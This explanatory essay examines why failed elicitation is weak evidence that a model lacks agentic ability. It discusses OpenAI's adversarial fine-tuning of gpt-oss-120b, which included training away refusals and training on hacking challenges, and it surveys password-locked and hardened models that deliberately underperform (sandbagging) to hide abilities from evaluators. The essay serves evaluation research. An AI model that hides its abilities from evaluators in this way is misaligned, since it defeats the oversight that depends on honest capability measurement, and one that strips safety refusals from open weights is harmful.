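# Failed elicitation as evidence that an AI model cannot act as an agent

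## What a failed attempt to turn a model into an agent can show

Before releasing a model, AI companies sometimes test whether it can work as an agent. An agent pursues a task over many steps, choosing actions, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and reacting to the results. A model acts as an agent if it tries to fix a software bug by opening the code, editing it, running the tests and trying a different fix when they fail, but not if it only explains the bug in a chat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adds that agents work with little or no human oversight.

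That independence makes agents useful but also worrying, because they act directly on files, accounts and other people's computers. One response is to build a model that only answers questions and release it as a tool. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, which would form theories about the world and assign probabilities to answers, with no lasting goals and no other means of acting. Developers also have practical reasons to build only a tool, since training a model to act costs money and a small model for translation or summaries doesn't need that ability.

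Somebody could still deliberately turn a tool into an agent. Even the Scientist AI plan allows for this, and with most models it takes no unusual methods. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone can download the weights and train them further, and the developer can't take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore argues that an assessment should consider what a well-resourced actor could get from the weights by further training, whatever the model does on the day of release. One capable team is enough, since it can publish its modified version for ordinary users to run.

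Some evaluators try to make a model dangerous before attackers do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that tests of a model as released miss what determined attackers will do to it. They trained gpt-oss, an open-weight model from their employer, OpenAI, to be as dangerous as they could make it, but its hacking ability improved little. Whether such a result is reassuring depends on how good the attempt was.

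### How evaluators make the attempt

Elicitation is any effort to bring out a model's best performance. It can be as simple as writing a better prompt. Fine-tuning goes further and changes the weights by training an already trained model on a narrower set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, such as a full record of a person or a stronger model fixing a bug, command by command. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the behavior in rewarded attempts more likely.

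Reinforcement learning can find strategies that no recorded example contains. But if only a finished task earns reward and a weak model never finishes one, training has nothing to learn from and the score stays at zero.

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of turns (many engineers call it a "harness"). Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats the two as one unit, so a test of an agent is always a test of the model and the scaffold together. The environment is the set of tasks, tools and scoring in which the agent is trained or tested.

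Scores often take the form pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each try has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Pass@10 is a fair measure for an attacker who can retry in private, but an attacker who must avoid notice inside a live system may get only one try.

### Why an attempt can fail

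If an evaluator spends a month trying to turn a model into an agent and the model still can't complete a task, there are at least five possible explanations.

The attempt may have failed because no affordable amount of further work would make the model a competent agent. The model may be too small, or it may lack so much knowledge that the developer would have to train a new one. A developer hoping to release the model would like this explanation to be true, and sometimes it is.

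An attempt may also fail because the training was too short. Evaluators often report its length in steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and a large step count can make the training seem more extensive than it was. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), an attack that runs for thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A learning curve that was still rising when the money ran out is a clear warning that training stopped too early. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached its limit or may just be slow to start improving.

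The attempt may have failed because the training settings were wrong. The learning rate, for example, sets how much each training step changes the model. If it is too high, training damages what the model already knew, and if it is too low, the model barely changes. The training method can also be at fault. Supervised fine-tuning on recordings of human experts teaches the model to work as a person would, but the model may do better with habits no person has, such as checking its score every few minutes.

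The attempt may have failed because the environment or the scaffold was poor. The training tasks might be too few, too alike, or so hard that the model never earns a reward to learn from. Wallace and colleagues list a small, patchy training set and a simple scaffold among the reasons they might not have reached the model's maximum performance. Changing the scaffold can shift scores considerably even when the weights stay the same. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares scaffolds for three Claude models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that an assistant has to answer by browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. On the easiest level, changing the scaffold moved scores by 25, 13 and 3 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. On the next level, the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points, so better models don't always need less help from the scaffold.

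Finally, the scoring may have missed a success. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. One of the company's researchers then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness and so were impossible to reproduce exactly. After these problems were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. Because the scaffold also changed, the rise can't be attributed to the grading alone, but an evaluator who had stopped at 42% would have badly underestimated the model. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found that in some of its own tasks agents were told to reach a certain score but failed unless they exceeded it.

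When an evaluator uses reinforcement learning, scoring that marks correct attempts as wrong harms training as well as the final measurement. The model gets no reward for those attempts, so it learns to avoid them.

Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model scores 0% over many trials, the usual cause is a broken task, not an incapable agent. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a small model that nobody has trained to use tools. Such a model may score 0% because it can't do the task, and only reading the records of its attempts can show whether it made real mistakes. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning that rewards success partly counteracts sandbagging, but it can fall short for any of the reasons above.

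### "This attempt failed" and "no affordable attempt would succeed"

A failed attempt shows that one training run and one scaffold did not produce a working agent on one set of tasks. People often infer from this that no affordable attempt would succeed, but that claim needs quite different evidence. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, describes a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the capability as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

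The stronger claim needs the word "affordable" because without it the claim would be false of almost any model. Someone with unlimited money could overwrite the weights entirely and train a better model in their place. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical skill, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, who could not afford to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Other evaluators could reasonably choose a different limit. What is affordable also changes over time, since training methods improve and computing gets cheaper while published weights stay published. Two years after a model's release, a small company may be able to afford an attempt that would have cost too much in the month of release.

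Showing even that a model fails in the configuration under test takes more trials than one might expect. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats this as a statistical test. The evaluator picks a success rate that would be worrying, runs a number of independent trials, and checks whether the results justify concluding that the true rate is lower. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, and to exclude a 5% rate with 95% confidence an evaluator needs 59 failures without a single success. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little data to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

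More trials would reduce the uncertainty from a small sample. They would not show that a longer run or a better scaffold would also fail, and they would not correct the errors of a broken grader.

This is why writers on evaluation tend to say that tests set only a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task shows a model can do that task, but not how much more it could do. Bengio and colleagues state that current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, supports them with numerous cases in which researchers brought hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

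A failed attempt can still be evidence about what a model can do. If a skilled team with a large budget tries hard to make a model into an agent and fails, that is some reason to think it can't be done cheaply. A half-hearted weekend attempt is much weaker evidence, because it would have been less likely to succeed even if the model had the ability.

### How far a failure should lower belief

That likelihood has a name, sensitivity, or s for short. It is the chance that an elicitation attempt would succeed if the model did have the hidden capability, meaning an ability that the model does not show when first tested but that affordable elicitation would bring out. Let P be the evaluator's belief, before the attempt, that the hidden capability exists. It might rest on the model's size, its scores on other tests, or what similar models turned out to be able to do. Assume also that the attempt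 never produces a false success. Then Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the belief after a failure:

P(1−s) / (P(1−s) + 1−P)

The numerator is the chance that the model has the capability and the attempt misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the model lacks the capability, in which case the attempt always fails.

Suppose 50 out of 100 models have the hidden capability, so that P is 50%. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the attempt succeeds on 40 of those 50 and fails on the other 10. It also fails on all 50 models that lack the capability. Since 10 of the 60 failures are on capable models, the evaluator's belief that a model has the capability should be about 17% after a failure. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the attempt fails on 40 of the 50 capable models, so there are 90 failures in all and belief after a failure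 is 40 out of 90, or about 44%. This is only slightly below the initial 50%, so the evaluator has learned little from the failure.

The US Navy used the same reasoning in 1968 to look for the lost submarine Scorpion. Searchers estimated the probability that the wreck lay in each square of the sea floor, and how likely they were to spot it if it was there, which depended on the water's depth. Finding nothing in a shallow square was strong evidence that the wreck was not there, while finding nothing in a very deep square was weaker evidence.

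The starting belief also matters. Someone who was 90% sure that a model could become an agent should still be about 64% sure after an attempt with a sensitivity of 0.8 fails. Two people who agree on how good a failed attempt was can therefore still reasonably disagree about the model.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single failure only if they are independent. Starting from a 50% belief that the model can act as an agent, one failure at a sensitivity of 0.5 lowers that belief to about 33%, and a second, independent failure at the same sensitivity lowers it to 20%. If both attempts used the same faulty environment, the second adds almost no evidence, and belief should stay near 33%. Anthropic warns that in ordinary testing, several trials can fail together because of one limit, such as too little memory on the machine.

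Assuming no false successes is also a simplification, because an agent can find the answers online or exploit a loophole in the grader. If one in ten attempts on a model without the capability succeeded this way, the 17% in the first example would become about 18%. This correction is small next to the effect of s, which evaluators rarely report.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that most technical reports for frontier open-weight models leave out tests in which somebody modifies the model. It identifies only one such model, gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. Companies' general safety policies add little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks on whether its elicitation would match the efforts of real attackers. The company listed prompting, fine-tuning and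 tool use as methods but offered no evidence that they would be enough. Bengio and colleagues ask that every evaluation report describe its elicitation procedure, which would at least let outsiders make their own guess at s.

For now, s has to be guessed from individual cases. Some researchers test whether an elicitation method can find an ability they already know a model has. This measures s directly, though an ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier to bring out than one that ordinary training left half-formed. Others compare an early estimate of a model's ability with a later one that took more effort, using the same weights. These comparisons are closer to the real situation, but the published ones are probably a skewed sample, since a retest that overturns the first result makes a better paper than one that confirms it.

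## OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b, which found little gain

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could. The account by Wallace and colleagues makes this the best-documented case of a developer trying hard to increase its own model's dangerous capabilities and finding little gain.

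The model could already work as an agent. OpenAI had trained it to browse the web, run Python code and call developer-defined tools, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The experiment therefore shows how much one more round of training added to a model that already had a lot of practice acting as an agent. We should expect smaller gains in that case. The experiment can't show whether a pure chat model could become an agent.

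OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the capability level that its safety policy calls "High". In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed-weight model that it had judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity.

### How OpenAI played the attacker

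Wallace and colleagues simulated an expert attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. They continued the reinforcement learning of a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b on the system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few outsiders have a training system as good, which is the best reason to take the result seriously.

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's model card. If an hour costs $2, that comes to about $4 million, so an attacker with a seven-figure budget could use roughly as much computing to change the model as OpenAI used in the run that produced it. But that budget is for a hypothetical attacker, and Wallace and colleagues don't report how many training steps or chip-hours their own runs took, so readers can't tell how close they came to it.

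In the first stage of training, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until its refusal rate on them fell to nearly 0%. The model kept its scores on a general science benchmark.

The second stage, for the hacking version, used capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which the player has to find a secret string, the flag, by breaking a cipher, taking a program apart or getting into a deliberately vulnerable server. They suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the flag. OpenAI trained on 264 challenges that were written for high-school or college players or had no assigned level. The model worked in a terminal with standard security software and could browse the web. Many contest solutions are online, so the team blocked the websites that o3 listed as carrying them, along with any page that contained the flag, and saw no cheating.

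OpenAI kept two other groups of challenges out of the training data. One was Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 professional-level challenges, from which OpenAI dropped a few that overlapped with its own. The team used Cybench for early stopping, which meant checking the model's score on it during training and keeping the version from before the model began memorising its training tasks. The other was OpenAI's own set of professional challenges, which it saved for the final test.

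The design is careful because the final score comes from tasks that influenced neither the training nor the decision to stop. But Cybench is a rough guide to when to stop. With at most 40 tasks, each success is worth at least 2.5 points, so a lucky result could end a run early. Wallace and colleagues plot the biology run's progress against training steps but show no such curve for the hacking run, which might have levelled off or might still have been improving slowly.

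### The hacking results

On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the error bars. It scored 3 percentage points below o3. The score was pass@12, which OpenAI estimated from 16 runs at each challenge. Error bars on tests like this are several points wide, so the result rules out a large gain but not a modest one.

OpenAI also tested the model on five cyber ranges, rating four as easy and one as medium. Cyber ranges are emulated computer networks in which an agent has to carry out several steps to reach a goal, so they are closer to a real operation than a single puzzle is. Without hints, every model scored 0%, including o3. Wallace and colleagues imply that hints produced some successes, but OpenAI's card states that no model solved any scenario even with them.

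Those zeros show that the model was far from running an attack by itself. They are much less useful for measuring the effect of training, because a model that improved from hopeless to poor would score 0% both times. A small chance of success could also go undetected in the 30 trials OpenAI ran for each evaluation. If that means 30 per scenario, an agent with a 9% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 30 about 6% of the time. That agent would have about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 tries.

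Wallace and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning, but they tried other methods in addition to it. They fine-tuned the model to imitate successful runs by an internal predecessor of o3, then repeated this after having gpt-oss rewrite the messages in its own words, in case the other model's style had hurt the results. They also changed the scaffold so that at each step the model proposed several next actions and picked the one it thought best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

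The last option was simply to try more often. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the pass@k scores:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α reflects how much the attempts fail together. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but if α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, because the model tends to get stuck in the same place. From this curve, OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

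They call the estimate naive, and it depends on the curve keeping its shape well beyond the scores it was fitted to. Making hundreds of attempts is also realistic only for an attacker who can retry in private, for instance by searching downloaded source code for flaws.

### Why the biology scores rose more

In biology, the same approach produced clear gains on several tests. The largest was on a set of long written questions about biological threats, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

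According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement came because the model stopped refusing and got better at looking things up on the web. The first change is hardly a new ability, because the model already had the knowledge and the refusals hid it. Refusals also produced a misleading score in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a more recent comparison of models on security tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench after refusing all 117 attempts before using any tools.

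The gains from fine-tuning stopped sooner on biology tasks that required skill as well as knowledge. OpenAI built a training set for finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because early experiments had shown that the model trailed experts most on this task. The model still fell short of the experts after this training. Letting several copies of it vote on each answer didn't help either.

The two big sources of gain, removing refusals and browsing the web, could add little in hacking. The original model had never refused a task in OpenAI's hacking tests. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something that helped it progress in only 4%.

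### Whether the model was already near its limit

Wallace and colleagues attribute the small hacking gain to weaknesses in the model's general agentic skill. In the records of failed attempts, they found few mistakes specific to hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misjudged how long a tool would run, made errors in calling tools, gave up on promising approaches and sometimes just guessed. OpenAI had already trained the model heavily in general agentic skill before release, so the researchers weren't surprised that hacking practice didn't fix these problems.

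This explanation is plausible, and reading the records is the right way to find out why a model fails. But the failures show only that the model was short of general skill, not that further training couldn't supply it. A person who keeps running out of time in exams may have reached their limit, or may never have practised the right thing.

Some of the 264 challenges may also have contributed nothing to training. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and each attempt earns a pass or a fail. The model learns from a problem only if the group contains both, so challenges it always solves or never solves are useless for training. Gpt-oss did well on high-school challenges from the start, so many of those could have been useless. Wallace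 and colleagues don't specify their reward scheme in this detail, so this is only a suspicion about their run.

OpenAI admits that its training set was small and patchy. The set had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI also used a simple scaffold, although other researchers had got better results from scaffolds that keep track of progress and hand parts of a task to helper agents. In its model card, OpenAI goes further and calls the hacking scores likely lower bounds, because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially.

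The most important gap for judging agents is that OpenAI chose not to fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI also tracks this ability under its safety policy and tests it with software engineering and research tasks. Wallace and colleagues considered gpt-oss far below the policy's High level for self-improvement and thought more fine-tuning was unlikely to raise its agentic abilities much. They reckoned that little hidden ability was left because the original training had included many software and research tasks.

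That could well be right, but it is a forecast. The hacking result supports it somewhat, since those tasks also involved long work in a terminal. But the interpretation of that result already assumes that training had stopped improving the model's general skill. Nobody tested this assumption by training the model on a broad range of agent tasks and checking whether its score changed. Other teams have since made large gains by training Qwen models this way, though from much lower starting points.

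OpenAI's failed attempt is decent evidence that a skilled team with a good training system won't get much more hacking ability out of gpt-oss-120b from a few hundred contest puzzles and a simple scaffold. It is considerably weaker evidence that nobody could make the model a better agent at an affordable price. The first, narrower claim may have been enough for the release decision, because o3 was itself well below OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity, and gpt-oss would have had to gain far more than a few points to matter. The comparison with o3 isn't perfectly even, however, since OpenAI gave o3 no hacking training for it.

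### What METR's review could and couldn't fix

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method before release. METR has published an account of its involvement. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text.

The reviewers' recommendations had to concern better elicitation or extra tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The reviewers based these on an early draft, a description of the training data, and records from o4-mini, a private OpenAI model on which the company had first tried the method. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

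METR made 17 recommendations, marked six of them as highly urgent, and reports that OpenAI indicated it had adopted nine. The table in METR's review adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on further tests, and one of three requests for information. It doesn't count METR's single suggestion for reducing risk as adopted. A likely reason for the difference is that METR counts its request for clear criteria for calling a model High as only partly met. OpenAI told METR that it has internal thresholds for biology but didn't share them. Across all reviewers, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations and says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers called urgent.

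OpenAI's researchers checked their training settings with colleagues and changed them where necessary, which makes a badly tuned run less likely. They also added training data on faulty laboratory protocols and tested a scaffold in which the model chooses among its own proposals. They expected little from this kind of scaffold, so they declined to apply it to every test.

The 14-day rule may have mattered more than the number of items adopted. It kept METR from asking for months of training, which could have tested whether the model's general agentic skill could still improve. METR also notes that it wasn't asked about actors with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

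### What outsiders have got from the same weights

Many people could have tried to beat OpenAI's estimate. Gpt-oss-120b was downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published paper in which fine-tuning these weights produced a clearly better hacking agent.

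The lack of published attempts supports OpenAI's estimate only a little, because criminals don't publish their results and researchers who want a strong open model now have newer ones to start from. A long list of serious attempts that failed would be much stronger evidence.

Outsiders' published scores for gpt-oss-120b as a software agent differ widely from OpenAI's. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs that people have checked for fairness, and an agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI reports 62.4% for the model, while *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 26.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a simple public scaffold.

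Differences in the test can't account for most of the gap. OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 tasks, but the model would still have scored about 59.5% if it had failed the other 23. Even at the lowest of the model's three settings for how long it reasons before acting, OpenAI measured 47.9%. The scaffold is therefore the most likely main cause.

Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, looked through the public records of the low-scoring runs and found that the model had called a file-editing tool 860 times although the scaffold didn't provide it. The model had learned to use that tool during training. OpenAI had also trained the model on its own message format, Harmony. Most software converts this into a more common format, which can garble the model's output.

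To find out which tools the model expected, Mavrin ran the smaller gpt-oss-20b with no tools defined and recorded what it tried to call. He then built a scaffold that supplied those tools and kept the original format. The model didn't call the tools reliably when he described them in the place that OpenAI's documentation recommends, but it did when he moved the same descriptions to the system message, which opens the conversation. In the finished scaffold, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4%, close to the 60.7% that OpenAI had published.

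The scaffold very likely explains gpt-oss-120b's 36-point gap, but Mavrin didn't rerun that model, so this isn't proven. Anyone judging the model by its 26% result would have concluded that it was a poor agent. OpenAI's own hacking test probably didn't have this problem, because the company knew which tools and format it had trained the model on.

### Larger gains on weaker models

Training on contest puzzles has worked much better on other open models. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, turned 658 public challenges into working training environments. Two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempted them, sometimes with hints from solutions that contestants had posted online. The team kept 486 recordings of successful attempts, removed the hints and fine-tuned Qwen3 models to imitate them. The largest, Qwen3-32B,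 went from solving 22.0% of 323 test challenges to 31.9%. Its score rose almost linearly with the number of recordings, so more data would probably have raised it further.

The same group's earlier paper, *Cyber-Zero* (2025), used no working environments. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 acted as the contestant while another simulated the output of each command, guided by a posted solution. Supervised fine-tuning on 9,464 of these simulated sessions raised Qwen3-32B's score from the same 22.0% to 33.4%.

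| Model and training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 486 recordings | 13.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, 486 recordings | 20.1% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 486 recordings | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, 9,464 invented sessions | 22.0% | 33.4% |

These gains make it less likely that a small training set explains OpenAI's result. The 486 recordings came from 274 challenges, about as many as the 264 that OpenAI used, so a set that small can still produce a ten-point gain. The initial gap between a model and its teacher seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3, the better of the two teacher models, scored 30.3% on the same tests, and Qwen3-32B ended up slightly above it. Gpt-oss-120b had far less to gain from imitation, because its teacher was a predecessor of o3 and gpt-oss-120b was already close to o3.

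*Cyber-Zero* tested a small 7B model that other researchers had fine-tuned to fix software bugs. The model failed every challenge in all three test sets, but after training on the invented sessions it solved 16.7% of them. The Qwen model it was built from solved 10.8% without any hacking training, so the earlier fine-tuning had probably narrowed what the model would do. An evaluator who relied on the initial score of zero would have underestimated what the weights could do.

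If much of the gain from fine-tuning depends on how much stronger the teacher is than the student, OpenAI's estimate could become too low as better teachers appear. *Beyond Success Rate*, a 2026 comparison, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the challenges in a hard version of Cybench. Zhuo and colleagues avoided models by OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies restrict the use of their output for training, but a criminal wouldn't feel bound by those restrictions. Some of the newest models refuse most hacking tasks, which makes them harder to use as teachers. Even so, someone who fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b today could find a much stronger teacher than OpenAI had in the summer of 2025, and nobody has published the result of trying.

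## Password-locked models, where the hidden ability is known to be there

How reassuring OpenAI's small gain on gpt-oss-120b is depends on the sensitivity of its method, meaning how often the method succeeds on models that have a hidden capability. More work on that model alone can't measure sensitivity, because when a method fails on an ordinary model, nobody knows whether it missed a capability or there was none to find. Doctors have the same problem with a new blood test, and they solve it by trying the test on patients whose illness a biopsy has already confirmed.

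AI evaluators can usually confirm that a model has a hidden ability only by eliciting it. Known cases therefore leave out every ability that nobody has found, which makes elicitation look more reliable than it is. Evaluators can avoid this problem with a known-answer test, in which they hide an ability on purpose and check whether a given elicitation method finds it.

### Hiding an ability behind a password

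The standard version comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer well when a problem came with the right password, and to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. For programming, they locked a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and had it imitate Pythia-1B, a model about a seventh of its size.

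The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. It contains no hint about how to solve the problem, so anything the model can do with the password, it could already do. The score with the password therefore gives a known level of ability to compare elicitation methods against. The researchers tried each method without the password and measured how much of the gap between the locked score and the password score it closed.

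They did this with programming problems, competition mathematics, explanations of mistakes in code, and multiple-choice exam questions. A fifth, artificial task let them train tiny models from scratch.

On the mathematics problems, neither worked examples in the prompt nor two common tricks for getting round a model's refusals unlocked the hidden ability. Paraphrases of the password also failed, and only near-copies worked. But the researchers made no special effort to make the models resist clever prompting, so they are a fairer test of fine-tuning than of prompting.

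### How much fine-tuning recovered

Supervised fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. Where the answer was a long piece of text, such as a program, training on a single example several hundred times was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because a single-letter answer gives the model much less information than a whole program. Each run took about an hour on one H100 chip, or around $2 at the price used above for gpt-oss. The researchers chose the length of training by looking at test scores, which slightly inflates the results.

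The exception was explaining mistakes in code, where training on examples based on GPT-4's explanations left the model well short of its score with the password, however many it saw. Training on examples from a strong version of the same model raised it to that score. A model apparently learns best from work it could have produced itself, which is also why OpenAI had gpt-oss rewrite another model's messages in its own words.

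When the example answers came from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below what they could do with the password, and more examples didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this matters for real safety tests. Anthropic had looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on the output of an earlier Claude, and a method like that can fail to bring out everything the newer model can do.

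Training on examples from one subject also helped unlock others. Training on 512 algebra problems unlocked geometry and number theory as well. A model with locks on both programming and mathematics recovered much of its ability in both when trained on examples of only one, even if each had its own password. On the exam questions, the benefit depended more on which subject the examples came from.

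Reinforcement learning without any examples was less reliable. In the simplest version, the model tried 640 problems, a program marked the answers, and the model trained on 64 of the best. Fifty rounds of this took about three hours on one chip. This training recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, as long as the model it imitated when locked was reasonably good. In mathematics, the imitated model, Pythia-1B, was so poor that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward, and it learned much less. When the lock made the model produce random text, it learned nothing.

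Locked models that first trained on 16 answers from a middling model often needed less reinforcement learning to reach a high score than locked models without that training. An evaluator who reports that reinforcement learning failed should therefore also say whether the model was first trained on any examples.

One objection is that a short round of fine-tuning added the lock, so it is unsurprising that more fine-tuning can remove it. The researchers tested this with the artificial task, in which they trained very small models to apply chains of simple functions to four numbers. Some of these models had the lock from the start of training, and they needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it later. The difference is real but small, and the total number of examples was still low. It is unknown whether the difference would stay small in a model thousands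 of times larger.

### Sturdier locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) hid abilities more thoroughly by combining a password with circuit breaking. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, describe circuit breaking as retraining that pushes a model's internal representations away from their original values. The models they built this way still answered well with the password, so the ability was intact. According to a summary in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar et al., 2026), fine-tuning could recover the abilities hidden in *The Elicitation Game* on code generation, but prompting couldn't.

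Fine-tuning doesn't always recover more of the hidden ability than prompting does, though. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral models of the kinds that *The Elicitation Game* had built on multiple-choice questions. The two password-locked models scored 58% and 51% when the prompt contained five worked examples. After fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers, they averaged 28% and 18% over five runs, about what guessing among four options would give. One circuit-broken model scored 27% with the prompt and 58% with fine-tuning, while the other stayed below 30% with both methods.

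These failures fit the earlier finding that a multiple-choice answer is a poor example to learn from. The settings may also be to blame, since Niyigaba and colleagues tuned every method on the same 400 general exam questions, but an outside evaluator could easily make the same choices. Scores also varied a great deal between runs of the same method. In the 28% case, the spread was 17 points either side of the average, so an evaluator who trained the model only once could have concluded either that it had a hidden ability or that it didn't. Repeating the training several times takes little compute when each run is this short.

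Finke and colleagues go further and argue that unlocking an easy model is weak evidence of a method's strength, because almost any method would have worked. They worked on a practical task, finding security flaws in C and C++ code, and focused on kinds of flaw that a small model usually misses. They compared an ordinary Qwen model, a password-locked copy, and a copy they had hardened against elicitation. The table gives the share of difficult flaws each model reported.

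| What the testers did | Ordinary model | Password-locked | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 71% | 1% | 0% |
| Asked over ten rounds | 76% | 39% | 0% |
| Trained for 64 steps on unrelated chat | 32% | 31% | 3% |
| Trained for 2 steps on a weaker model's answers | 24% | 61% | 8% |

The methods that partly unlocked an ordinary password-locked model recovered almost none of the hardened model's hidden ability. Their measured sensitivity therefore depends on how well the ability is hidden, and a figure for "fine-tuning" from one kind of model cannot be applied to another. The hardened model did show the ability after much more training on unrelated chat. It was still withholding it after 384 steps, but at 512 steps it found 40% of the difficult flaws. By 768 steps the training had begun to damage the model, and its output was becoming incoherent. An evaluator who stopped a little early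 or a little late would have missed the ability.

The first column matters just as much for ordinary evaluations. The score of the model with no lock fell from 71% to 32% after 64 steps of training on unrelated chat, and to 24% after two steps on a weaker model's answers. Elicitation can damage the ability it is meant to reveal, so an evaluator who trains a model, tests only the result and finds a low score may be measuring that damage. Testing before and after would catch this in a model that performs openly, but in a model with a hidden ability both scores could be low.

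None of these attempts used good examples from a stronger model, so the table is consistent with good examples having worked elsewhere. It shows what can happen when an evaluator has only weaker material.

### A locked agent

Most of these tests ask for a single answer, but the UK government's AI Security Institute included an agent in an exercise on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models and another team, which didn't know how they had been made, had to work out which were hiding an ability.

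Two of the five were password-locked. Both started as Llama-3.3-70B and imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B when locked. Cedar underperformed on nearly everything, while Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges, which it had to solve by running commands and Python code. Oak's "password" was a slight difference in how the prompt laid out the list of tools.

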